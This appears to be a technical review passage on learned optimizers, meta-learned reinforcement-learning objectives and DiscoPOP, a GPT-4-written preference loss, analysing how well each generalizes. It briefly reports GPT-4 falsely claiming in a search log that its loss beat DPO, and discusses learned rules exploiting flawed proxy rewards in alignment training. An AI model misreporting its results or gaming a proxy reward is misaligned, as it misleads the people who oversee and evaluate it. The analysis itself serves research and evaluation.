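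The gap between the learned optimizers with and without μP is convincing because almost nothing else differed. Their lead over AdamW is less convincing. Thérien and colleagues tested over 500 combinations of AdamW settings per task, but only at width 1,024. They then copied the best settings to wider networks, which usually works poorly without μP. They acknowledge that retuning AdamW at every width was not feasible. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison, and the learned optimizers beat it by a smaller margin.

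μP also helped in ways its theory doesn't cover. The optimizers with μP remained stable on networks with 16 layers instead of 3, and in runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times longer than in meta-training. Those without it often diverged or stopped making progress. The team suspects that stable activations help in all these cases, but they have no proof for depth or run length.

### Normalizing the update

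Moudgil and colleagues introduced two learned optimizers, Celo in 2025 and Celo2 in February 2026. Celo needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, but it didn't generalize to large tasks. According to *Celo2*, this was because Celo learned a schedule of step sizes along with the update rule. Celo2 learns only the rule, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam.

For this to work, the learned network must not be able to change the size of the step. Celo2 therefore divides the network's output by its own typical size:

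change in the weights = −η × Δ / rms(Δ),

where Δ is the raw output for a whole tensor, rms is its root mean square, and η is the user's learning rate. Suppose a tensor has just two weights and the network outputs 3 and −4. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the normalized values are 0.85 and −1.13. If the unfamiliar statistics of a huge model made the network output 30 and −40 instead, the normalized values would be exactly the same.

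The full version adds two ideas from hand-designed optimizers: it evens out the update across directions, as Muon does, and uses Adam for embeddings and other special parameters. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, in which very small networks learned to classify 8×8-pixel images in training runs of at most 2,000 steps.

Celo2 beat both AdamW and VeLO at training language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest of which was about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. On an image task with 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the time. It also roughly matched a well-tuned AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stalled.

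However, the best learning rate did not carry over to larger models. The team tried seven learning rates on each task and reported the best. The best rate was 0.000464 for the 30-million-parameter model, about 0.0002 for the next and 0.00002 for the largest. Using the smallest model's best rate on the largest model would have set it 23 times too high. This problem is not specific to Celo2, since AdamW's best rate fell even more, by a factor of about 99. But someone still had to adjust the rate for scale by testing on the large model, which μP is meant to make unnecessary.

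The comparison with Muon also shows how much of the performance comes from the hand-designed parts. On the 124-million-parameter model, the best version of Celo2 reached a validation loss of 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2 feeds the output of the learned network into the step that evens out directions, while Muon feeds in a running average of gradients. Otherwise the two differ only in their learning rates, which were tuned separately. The gap of 0.0005 is too small to say that the learned part helped.

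### Longer runs in meta-training

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* changes how learned optimizers are meta-trained but not how they are designed. Its method, ELO, is motivated by an inefficiency in ordinary meta-training. Every inner run begins from random weights, so the optimizer gets much more training on the first few hundred steps than on the later ones, where runs tend to fail.

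ELO saves the state of a run at the point where its loss was lowest, just before the run stalled or diverged. In the final version, 80% of later runs resume from a saved state instead of starting from scratch. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a half-trained optimizer kept encountering situations it could not handle. ELO therefore begins by training the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, and gradually shifts to rewarding it for lowering the loss.

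Applying ELO to Celo2, with Muon as the optimizer to imitate, produced an optimizer that beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still did better than plain Celo2 but worse than Muon. The researchers conclude that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They attribute part of the gap to the tiny meta-training tasks and suggest adding μP or CompleteP.

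Run length has so far been easier to extend than model size. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, meta-trained an optimizer on runs of 160 steps and used it for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many. The optimizer builds each update from averages of past gradients, and its learned network sets only the weight of each average and the step size. On a very small version of the language model BERT, it reached a validation loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam.

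This is weak evidence about scale, though, because all the test models were small and Adam ran at its default settings. Adam also trained the embedding and output layers in both cases. When Choi and colleagues limited the learned optimizer to the last 63 gradients, as in meta-training, its advantage on BERT disappeared. On a small GPT model, it took 2.3 times as long per step as Adam and improved the loss by less than half a percent.

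### Small tests can pick the wrong winner

The ELO team came close to choosing a bad setting for how often a run should resume from a saved state. They first compared the options on a small image task that was already larger than anything in meta-training, and the lowest value, 10%, gave the best loss. When they tried three of the options on the 124-million-parameter language model, higher values did better, and they settled on 80%.

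This check also makes ELO's win over Muon at 124 million parameters a little less impressive, because the team chose the setting using that same task. Muon stayed ahead on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which the team didn't use to choose the setting.

The search that produced Lion in 2023 included this kind of check. Lion is a symbolic optimizer, a short formula instead of a neural network. Google researchers evolved candidate programs on small tasks, then tested the best ones on progressively larger tasks and chose from those that still did well. Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of past ones, keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies it by the learning rate. Apart from weight decay, every weight therefore moves by the same amount at each step, regardless of the size of the gradients. As with Celo2, the user alone sets the size of the update.

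Testing finalists at larger sizes takes much less compute than running the whole search there, but it can only rule out failures that appear at the sizes tested. A check at 124 million parameters would have missed that ELO did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion.

### Broad meta-training or built-in invariance?

VeLO relied mainly on a broad meta-training distribution. μLO and Celo2 relied more on invariance, meaning that some property of the update stays the same at every size by construction. Invariance at first appears to be the much better approach, since Celo2, meta-trained with normalization for 4.5 GPU-hours, produced better results on large models than VeLO, meta-trained without it for 4,000 TPU-months.

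But other differences confound that comparison. Celo2 had its learning rate tuned on every task, while VeLO ran without tuning, as its designers intended. Celo2 also uses parts of Muon and Adam. The ablations in *Celo2*, which remove one ingredient at a time, separate these effects a little. On the 30-million-parameter language model, a version with a tuned learning rate but no normalization reached a validation loss of 3.96, compared with 3.81 with normalization. Adding normalization only after meta-training gave 3.99, slightly worse than leaving it out, so the learned rule has to be meta-trained with normalization to benefit from it.

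The μLO experiments are better evidence because tasks and compute were equal. All four learned optimizers in the table above were trained on networks of three widths. Without the μP rules, this was not enough to make them work on wider networks.

VeLO learned part of the right adjustment for model size from its varied training tasks. When Metz and colleagues used it to train transformers between 32 and 512 units wide, it took smaller steps on the wider ones, although no rule for this was built in. Meta-training can evidently teach an optimizer to adjust to model size within the range it covers, but a built-in rule continues to apply outside that range.

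Varying the networks used in meta-training still helps. With the μP rules in place, Thérien and colleagues found that meta-training on three widths gave better results on wide networks than meta-training on one, and the optimizer also performed better on longer runs. In the Celo2 ablations, task augmentation, which randomly rescales the weights of the meta-training networks, mattered most. Leaving it out raised the loss from 3.81 to 4.42, about four times the effect of leaving out normalization.

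Task augmentation is a form of breadth that teaches an invariance, because the optimizer has to work whatever the scale of the weights. Variety in the kind of task seems to have mattered less, since meta-training on four sets of tiny images was enough for language models and Atari games. Invariance, whether built in or learned through meta-training, therefore explains the successes on larger models better than breadth does. Breadth matters more where nobody knows what should stay constant, as with VeLO's trouble with partly trained models. The obvious remedy there would be to include such models in meta-training.

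### Most of the failures were visible

Most of these failures were easy to notice because they showed up in the training loss. The 100-million-parameter language model diverged, the 8-billion-parameter run was unstable, and the loss spiked when training switched from Adam to VeLO. The robot's failure to move was just as easy to see from its reward.

A few problems did not show in the training loss, but an ordinary check on held-out data was enough to reveal them. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, VeLO matched the best tuned Adam run on training loss but did much worse on held-out images. On the crystal-energy task, it reached a low training loss, but its test performance lagged behind Adam's until the team limited the size of the gradients. The ELO team found that learned optimizers overfit image models under the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) that suited AdamW,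 and needed stronger augmentation.

VeLO often makes much of its progress just before the end of a run, so a run whose loss curve looks poor halfway through may still finish well. The team also had to train a second 8-billion-parameter model with Adafactor to learn that VeLO was behind at that size, because VeLO's loss curve alone could not show it.

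## Reinforcement-learning objectives learned in simple environments and used in harder ones

Learned optimizers change how a network lowers its loss, but people still write the loss function. In reinforcement learning, researchers have also searched for the loss function itself, usually in small, simple environments, and then used the best one they found in harder environments.

A reinforcement-learning agent takes actions in an environment and collects rewards, such as points in a video game. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible, but this doesn't determine how to change the policy after a particular action, because the reward for a good action may arrive hundreds of steps later. Hand-written algorithms usually handle the delay with a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. They train it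 partly on its own later predictions, a technique called bootstrapping.

A meta-learned objective replaces some or all of these hand-written parts with a network or a formula. It takes in information about an agent's actions and rewards, and outputs how to change the policy and what the agent should predict. The search adjusts the objective so that agents trained with it get more reward.

In 2018 Rein Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method later used for VeLO, to find an objective called Evolved Policy Gradients. Oh, Hessel and colleagues point out in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that it transferred only to simulated robots similar to those in its meta-training. They wanted a rule that would work in entirely different environments, and called theirs Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

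### One update of Learned Policy Gradient

An LPG agent outputs a policy and a list y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. Nobody specified what the 30 numbers should mean. One update works like this:

1. The agent takes 20 steps in its environment.
2. For each step, LPG receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor (how much less a later reward counts), the probability the agent gave to the action it chose, and the list y before and after the step.
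3. An LSTM processes the steps from last to first, so its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards.
4. For each step, the LSTM outputs a number π̂ and a target list ŷ.
5. The agent's weights move in the direction π̂ × ∇ log π(a) − α × ∇ KL(y, ŷ), where π(a) is the probability of the chosen action and α sets the strength of the second term.

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a simple agent stores one score per action, chooses each of two actions with 50% probability, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If π̂ = 2, the probability of the chosen action rises to about 55%. If π̂ = −2, it falls to about 45%. In place of π̂, A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, uses how much better the action turned out than expected, which it calculates with its value function.

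The second term moves y towards ŷ. This has no effect on behavior until the LSTM has learned to use y. Using y helps because training episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps and each update covered only 20 steps, so information about a distant reward has to travel back through y.

To improve LPG, the team let agents make several updates, measured the reward the updated agents earned, and differentiated this reward through the updates with respect to the LSTM's weights. This gradient is called a meta-gradient.

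LPG's inputs do not include the screen image or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents with any kind of observation, any set of actions and a network of any size. This is a built-in invariance, like the ones in μLO and Celo2.

### From grid worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG in 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids where the agent collects objects. The other five were chains of steps where the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. LPG beat A2C on most of these environments.

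They then used LPG to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex. The agents outscored human players on 14 games, but LPG trailed A2C overall. It beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge. The team also had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand for the new games, whereas meta-training had adjusted them automatically.

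The 30 numbers in y contained something very like a value function. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as accurately as from a conventional value function, and could also recover values for discount factors LPG had not used. When the team supplied a conventional value function and searched only for the policy update, the resulting rule did worse than LPG.

LPG improved on Atari as the team added toy environments, especially the delayed chains. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that this comparison used only three sets of environments, and that the sets differed in both the number and type of environments they contained. To separate these factors, they meta-trained LPG on random samples of grid worlds, varying only the number of grids. More grids gave better results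 on MinAtar, a simplified version of Atari. But five hand-designed grids beat 64 random ones, because random grids rarely contain a difficult problem such as a long detour around a wall.

Jackson and colleagues then automated the choice of grids. Their method, GROOVE, trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, and favors grids where the A2C agent outscores the other by the most. Choosing grids by how far the learned rule's agent fell short of a perfect policy worked less well, perhaps because this favors grids that no algorithm could learn in the time available. GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, but fell short of the best hand-designed algorithms.

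### Rules that depend on the training horizon

LPG's rule stays the same however much training is left. A good rule should probably change during a run, because trying unfamiliar actions is useful early on but reduces reward at the end. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave LPG two more inputs: the fraction of the run completed and the logarithm of its total length. On unseen grid worlds, the new version did better at every run length they tried. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps. Adding a hand-written learning-rate schedule to the old version made almost no difference.

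This worked only with evolution strategies in place of meta-gradients. With meta-gradients, the rule showed no sign of adapting to run length. Computing a meta-gradient requires backpropagating through every update, but memory limits force researchers to stop after a few. The search then scores agents long before the end of their training, when exploration looks like wasted effort. Searches for learning-rate schedules have the same weakness when they score only short runs. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by using the score at the end of the run.

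They also added the completed fraction to Learned Policy Optimization, a more restricted objective. It replaces only the penalty that PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm, applies for changing the policy too much in one update. They meta-trained it on a single MinAtar game, and it beat PPO across MinAtar and on simulated robots, where runs were five times longer. The restriction probably helps because the rest of PPO already works in all these environments.

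### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, keeps much of LPG's design but replaces the toy environments with full video games. Its agents output a policy and two lists of predictions without a fixed meaning, one list for each situation and one for each combination of situation and action. They also output two predictions whose meaning people chose, including an ordinary estimate of each action's value.

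The meta-network is again an LSTM that processes a short stretch of play backwards. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, a converted copy of the released rule, counts 754,778 parameters. LPG outputs one number for the chosen action, whereas this network outputs target probabilities for all the actions, together with targets for both lists. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, gives the agent's loss in simplified form as

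loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms.

D is a distance like the KL divergence, z is the second list, and the hats mark the meta-network's targets. The auxiliary terms train the two predictions with a fixed meaning. The meta-gradient is a product of two factors:

effect of the rule on reward = effect of the rule on the agent's weights × effect of the agent's weights on reward.

The first factor takes a lot of computation and memory to calculate because the computer has to differentiate through training itself. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) explains that these requirements grow with the number of updates in the window, which often restricts researchers to small models and short windows. Kemaev and colleagues reorganized the calculation and cut memory use by up to 95%, and the DiscoRL team used their method. Kemaev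 and colleagues still consider it an open question whether such meta-gradients can work for networks with billions of parameters.

DeepMind released results for two versions of the rule. One of them, Disco57, was learned on 57 Atari games. According to the *Paper Notes*, it scored 13.86 on those games (an average over the middle half of results, where 1 is human level), higher than any published hand-designed rule. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of randomly generated games not used to train it, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 NetHack competition. NetHack is a long, intricate dungeon game, so going from Atari to NetHack is a much bigger change than going from one Atari game to another.

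Disco103's meta-training added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It also reached human level on the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero, DeepMind's planning system, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, though neither game was in its meta-training.

These results fit the earlier finding that more varied environments produce better rules, but they don't isolate the effect of variety. The search for Disco103 also had almost twice the compute, using 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 cores for 64 hours for Disco57. The grid-world experiments are smaller but provide cleaner evidence.

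Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that DiscoRL works on agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the ones used to discover it. One likely reason is that the meta-network processes an agent's outputs, and a wider agent still outputs the same kinds of probabilities and predictions. A learned optimizer, by contrast, works on the weights themselves. With DiscoRL, an ordinary optimizer turns the loss into weight changes, and its learning rate may still need adjusting for the agent's size.

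### Smaller agents and shorter runs

In November 2026 an independent researcher tested the released Disco103 at a smaller scale. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small networks for 4 million steps, whereas agents in DiscoRL's meta-training had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. The Atari agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015, and with GREMLIN, a rule meta-trained for the paper on 16 artificial games made from random neural networks. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

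| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 had beaten the best hand-designed methods under other conditions, but here it did worse than DQN, a much older method, on four of the six tasks. On Breakout, which was in its meta-training, it did barely better than a rule with random weights. The network, the observations and the run length all differed from meta-training, and Gaspard used the same learning rate for every task, so it is unclear which of these caused the poor results.

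GREMLIN's results show that a test on similar environments can be misleading. GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on four artificial games that Gaspard had held back, but it scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The average for Space Invaders is also misleading, because three agents scored between 271 and 284 while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

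### Do formulas and language-model-written rules generalize better?

A short formula is easier to interpret and check than a rule made of several hundred thousand weights. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", which introduced Lion, suggested that formulas should also generalize better. Goldie and colleagues tested this by comparing several ways of producing the same kind of rule. They trained a neural network, copied it into another network of the same or half the width, fitted a formula to it, or asked a language model to write a rule in code, starting from a known algorithm.

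The language model's rules for PPO's penalty on large policy changes did worst in the meta-training environments and best in new ones. Goldie and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the rules had stayed close to PPO. The language model's version of a simple optimizer did best in both settings, though it had a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The language model's rules and the fitted formulas both failed badly for an optimizer with many more inputs, and one formula produced invalid numbers in new environments.

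The language model's rules seem to generalize because they start from human algorithms that already do. The fitted formulas had no such starting point, and their form alone did not clearly help. Only the neural network worked with many inputs over long runs, so it remains the most scalable option. However, each method had only one meta-training run, and the language model was o3-mini, which much stronger models have since replaced. Repeating the experiment with a current model might give different results for rules with many inputs.

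Formulas make it easier to recognize what a search has found. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for loss formulas using simple control tasks and grid worlds. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train a value function, when it started from scratch. When it started from DQN, it found two losses that also worked well on Atari. Both resembled existing fixes for DQN's tendency to overestimate values, so researchers could draw on what they already knew about those fixes.

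Comparisons of this kind usually hold network size constant. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, gives every rule a policy network with two layers of 256 units. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether the rules would rank the same on a larger network.

### When the true reward is missing

All of these experiments used the true reward, both to score the search and as an input to the rule in every new environment. LPG and DiscoRL transfer a way of learning from reward to new games. They contain no goal of their own, so an agent trained with them pursues whatever reward it receives. In alignment training, that reward would usually come from a reward model or another proxy. A more effective rule would then raise the proxy's score faster, including where the proxy is wrong.

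Researchers also used the true reward to adapt rules to new environments, choosing LPG's learning rate on Atari and tuning the language model's optimizers. If only a proxy is available, this tuning also fits the rule to the proxy.

The true reward also made failures easy to find. The scores show that Disco103 learned almost nothing on Breakout and that two GREMLIN agents collapsed on Space Invaders. Some language-model training is similar, such as training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where researchers can fit curves that predict the reward of longer runs. But there is no comparable score for whether people would endorse the behavior of a model trained with a machine-discovered preference loss.

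Even an accurate reward can hide a failure if it measures something slightly different from what people want. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's reward rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the reward was 0.12 lower than when neither had trained. By this measure, the agent had become slightly worse, but the team's reward had still risen because its partner had improved.

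Hand-written rules can have this problem too. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm, scored 18.5 with their usual partner and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In both tasks, Luo and Li could detect the problem because they knew which skill they cared about and could test it by swapping partners, but alignment researchers often don't know in advance which behavior has deteriorated.

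One possible remedy is to include flawed rewards in meta-training. Agents would train on an imperfect copy of the reward, while the search ranked rules by the true reward, which is available in a game. The search would then favor rules that still work when the reward is partly wrong. The grid-world results suggest that these rules would handle only the kinds of difficulty present in their training environments. The flaws built into the games would therefore have to resemble those of real reward models, including flaws that only a more capable model would find.

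## DiscoPOP: a preference loss written by a language model

A search for a preference loss has to rank its candidates by a proxy, because it has no game score to use. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write candidate losses, then ranked them by the scores GPT-4 gave to the answers of models trained with them. The search produced DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization), a loss that did well in most of its early tests. Its strange shape means that it at first pushes the model towards the answers people rejected.

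### How the search worked

Every candidate was a loss for preference pairs that could take the place of DPO's log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where ρ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The prompt gave GPT-4 the code and scores of four human-designed losses, including DPO, and told it that β was 0.05. The search then repeated five steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote a short rationale, a name and the code for a new loss.
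2. A unit test checked that the code ran properly. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
3. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, already fine-tuned on conversations, trained with the new loss for two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs. This took around 30 minutes on eight GPUs.
4. The trained model answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 marked its answers from 0 to 10.
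5. GPT-4 received the average mark and proposed the next loss.

The team tested about 100 losses this way and kept all other training settings fixed. In the published log of one run, GPT-4 first added a margin to DPO, which scored 7.709. It then tried a margin that varied with the model's confidence, which scored 7.519. Adding DPO to a hinge loss scored 7.738, and reweighting that sum scored 7.856. All four scored below DPO's 7.888.

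Sakana AI, the company where two of the researchers worked, writes that GPT-4's rationales indicate "an intelligent thought and composition process". But in the log, after the third attempt, GPT-4 wrote that the new loss had slightly outperformed DPO, although its score was clearly lower. The scores still helped, at least in a smaller trial on image classification, where GPT-4's proposals were worse without them. The best losses from that trial were found using 5-epoch runs, and they also worked in 100-epoch runs and on other networks.

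### How much better than DPO?

DiscoPOP scored 7.916 on MT-Bench, 0.028 more than DPO. Over 160 marked answers, that is a total difference of less than five points. Lu and colleagues also scored the official Hugging Face version of the same model, also trained with DPO, at 7.810. The two DPO-trained models therefore differed by almost three times as much as DPO and DiscoPOP did.

DiscoPOP had only the sixth-highest score among the seven discovered losses that the team catalogued. The loss with the highest score, 7.978, later did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares pairs of answers. The team picked DiscoPOP because it did consistently well on further tasks. Those tasks were not part of the search, but they are not a fully independent test of DiscoPOP because the team used them to choose it.

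The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's output, in percent, with standard errors. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Comparison | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
| Same, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
| AlpacaEval, against the starting model | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 79.27 ± 1.24 |
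| Same, length-controlled | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| Summaries, against human-preferred ones | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| Same, length-controlled | 82.82 | 81.88 |
| Summaries, against the starting model | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 53.46 ± 1.52 |
| Same, length-controlled | 54.64 | 55.10 |

DiscoPOP was ahead on conversation, while DPO was level or slightly ahead on three of the four summarization measures. DiscoPOP's clearest win was 65.18 against DPO's 63.34, but the standard errors reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. The official DPO model scored 59.88 on the same measure, 3.5 points below the other DPO model, and that gap is nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead.

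These results support the claim that GPT-4 found a loss roughly as good as DPO, and perhaps a little better for conversation, but they don't support anything stronger. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists DiscoPOP as a built-in option and describes it as outperforming other losses on three tasks, including summarization.

### The dip and the hump

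DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential one:

loss = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) × exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05.

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and sets the share of the exponential part. Because τ is small, nearly all of the switch from one part to the other happens while βρ is between −0.2 and 0.2.

| βρ | Share of exponential part | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
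|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −0.119 (dip) | 9% | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| −0.1 | 12% | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 (start of training) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.072 (hump) | 81% | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.474 | 0.607 |

DPO's loss falls throughout the table, while DiscoPOP's falls to a dip, rises to a hump and then falls again. DiscoPOP's loss rises even though both of its parts decrease as ρ grows. At the starting point, the exponential part is 0.31 higher than the DPO part, and shifting weight towards the exponential part raises the total faster than either part falls.

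Training starts at ρ = 0, on the slope between the dip and the hump. Minimizing the loss from there leads to the dip, where the model favors the rejected answer. At ρ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to βρ is about +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO, so DiscoPOP's first update pushes in the wrong direction, with a gradient about 1.5 times as large as DPO's.

Lu and colleagues noticed this and describe it as "negative gradients at the starting point". By the usual convention, the gradient there is positive and DPO's is negative. Their phrase makes sense if they mean the direction in which training moves ρ, which is opposite to the gradient. They also label the positions of the dip and hump, −2.37 and 1.44, as values of βρ, but the loss values they give match the formula only if the positions are values of ρ at β = 0.05.

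Theory gives a reason to avoid such a slope. If people prefer answer A to answer B more than half the time, any loss that always decreases with ρ is lower on average when the model favors A by some amount than when it favors B by the same amount. For small amounts, DiscoPOP's average loss is instead lower when the model favors B, because the loss is 0.874 at βρ = 0.1 and 0.787 at −0.1. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, derived a family of losses by hand, including DPO, and proved that the intended model is the best solution for every member, but DiscoPOP came with no such guarantee.

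DiscoPOP can still work because training updates the model in discrete steps. At β = 0.05 the hump is at ρ = 1.44, which a pair reaches when the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has risen about fourfold. That is a small change for an answer many tokens long, so a few noisy updates could plausibly carry most pairs over the hump. Beyond it, DiscoPOP's gradient is larger than DPO's, by a factor of 1.6 at βρ = 0.5. Lu and colleagues found that about 92% of the training pairs they examined from a movie-review task were beyond the hump.

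They suggest that the dip might even help by catching pairs with unreliable labels. About 1.35% of the movie-review pairs lay between the dip and the hump, and the two reviews in these pairs differed in sentiment by only 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. However, the published averages are inconsistent unless the figures for pairs below the dip and pairs beyond the hump were swapped. After correcting the swap, the average difference for pairs below the dip is also small, at 1.14. A simpler explanation is that the pairs the model fails to learn tend to be ambiguous, with or without a dip.

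Another discovered loss comes close to a controlled test of DiscoPOP's changing blend. It mixes the same two parts in fixed equal shares, so it has no dip or hump. It scored 7.925 on MT-Bench, slightly more than DiscoPOP, but only 10.27% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The changing blend may therefore have helped DiscoPOP, but the evidence is weak because each loss had only one training run.

### What happened at other values of β

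GPT-4's original code did not multiply ρ by β when it set the blend, so the shape of the loss would have changed with β. The search used only β = 0.05, so nobody could have noticed this while it ran. The researchers later added τ to keep the shape fixed as a function of βρ. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* calls DiscoPOP "discovered and written entirely by an LLM", which leaves out the researchers' correction.

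The repair still lets the dip and hump move when measured in ρ, the quantity that training actually changes:

| β | Dip at ρ | Hump at ρ | Relative gain in likelihood needed to reach the hump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | about 1,300 times |
| 0.05 | −2.37 | 1.44 | about 4 times |
| 2.5 | −0.047 | 0.029 | 1.03 times |

Lu and colleagues tested nine values of β on the movie-review task, using GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than the one in the search. The model had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and a separate classifier scored the result. At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP got more reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. Its reward was also generally higher at 0.5 and 1. The loss therefore worked over a fair range of β before it failed.

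At β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and its reward was about 0.15. The researchers hypothesize that training had settled in the dip. The formula makes this plausible, because at this β the hump is so far from the start that a few noisy steps are unlikely to carry a pair over it. The dip is also much worse. At its bottom, the rejected answer has become about 140,000 times more likely relative to the chosen one, compared with 11 times at β = 0.05.

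At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model collapsed and began outputting invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suspect that a very steep gradient around the dip and hump was the cause, and suggest limiting the size of gradients. Another possible cause is numerical overflow. Once βρ falls below about −89, exp(−βρ) is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, and multiplying the resulting infinity by a share that equals zero gives an invalid number. At β = 2.5, this happens when ρ reaches about −36, but at β = 0.05, ρ would have to reach about −1,770.

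The collapse is easy to see and would stop any training run. The failure at β = 0.01 is harder to notice. If every pair moved from the start to the bottom of the dip, DiscoPOP's loss would fall from 0.847 to 0.786, so training would appear to be working while the model learned the opposite of what people preferred. DPO's loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.754 for the same change in βρ.

The problem was easy to find here because a sentiment classifier could recognize a negative review. Even without a classifier, tracking how often the model favors the chosen answer would have helped, and Hugging Face's trainer logs this rate by default. But the rate can also mislead. In the original search, DiscoPOP had the lowest rate of the four losses the team plotted, despite scoring higher than DPO on MT-Bench.

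A β of 0.01 is not unusual. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a grid search on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in which β = 0.01 gave the highest accuracy on preference pairs at every size. The table of losses in Hugging Face's documentation has no warning that DiscoPOP failed at this value.

Lu and colleagues tested no model larger than the 7-billion-parameter one used in the search, so any claim about larger models is an inference. A larger model does not by itself require a different β, but teams often change the learning rate, batch size and answer length when they scale up. These changes can matter because DiscoPOP, unlike DPO, works only if early updates are big or noisy enough to carry most pairs over the hump. Lower learning rates and larger batches would make early steps smaller and steadier, which could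 leave more pairs in the dip. Tracking ρ over the first few hundred steps would be an easy way to check for this.

### Losses evolved on a simulated ant

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) moved the search further from language models, to a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The robot could already walk and had to learn, from 1,280 preference pairs, to walk without using one leg. The simulator provides a true reward, so the search could rank losses by the robot's actual performance.

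Their family of losses, Mirror Preference Optimization, generalizes the derivation of DPO. DPO compares logarithms of probabilities because it uses the KL divergence to measure distance from the reference model. Other distances lead to other functions in place of the logarithm, and the mathematical object that defines the distance is called a mirror map. In the version that worked best, training maximizes

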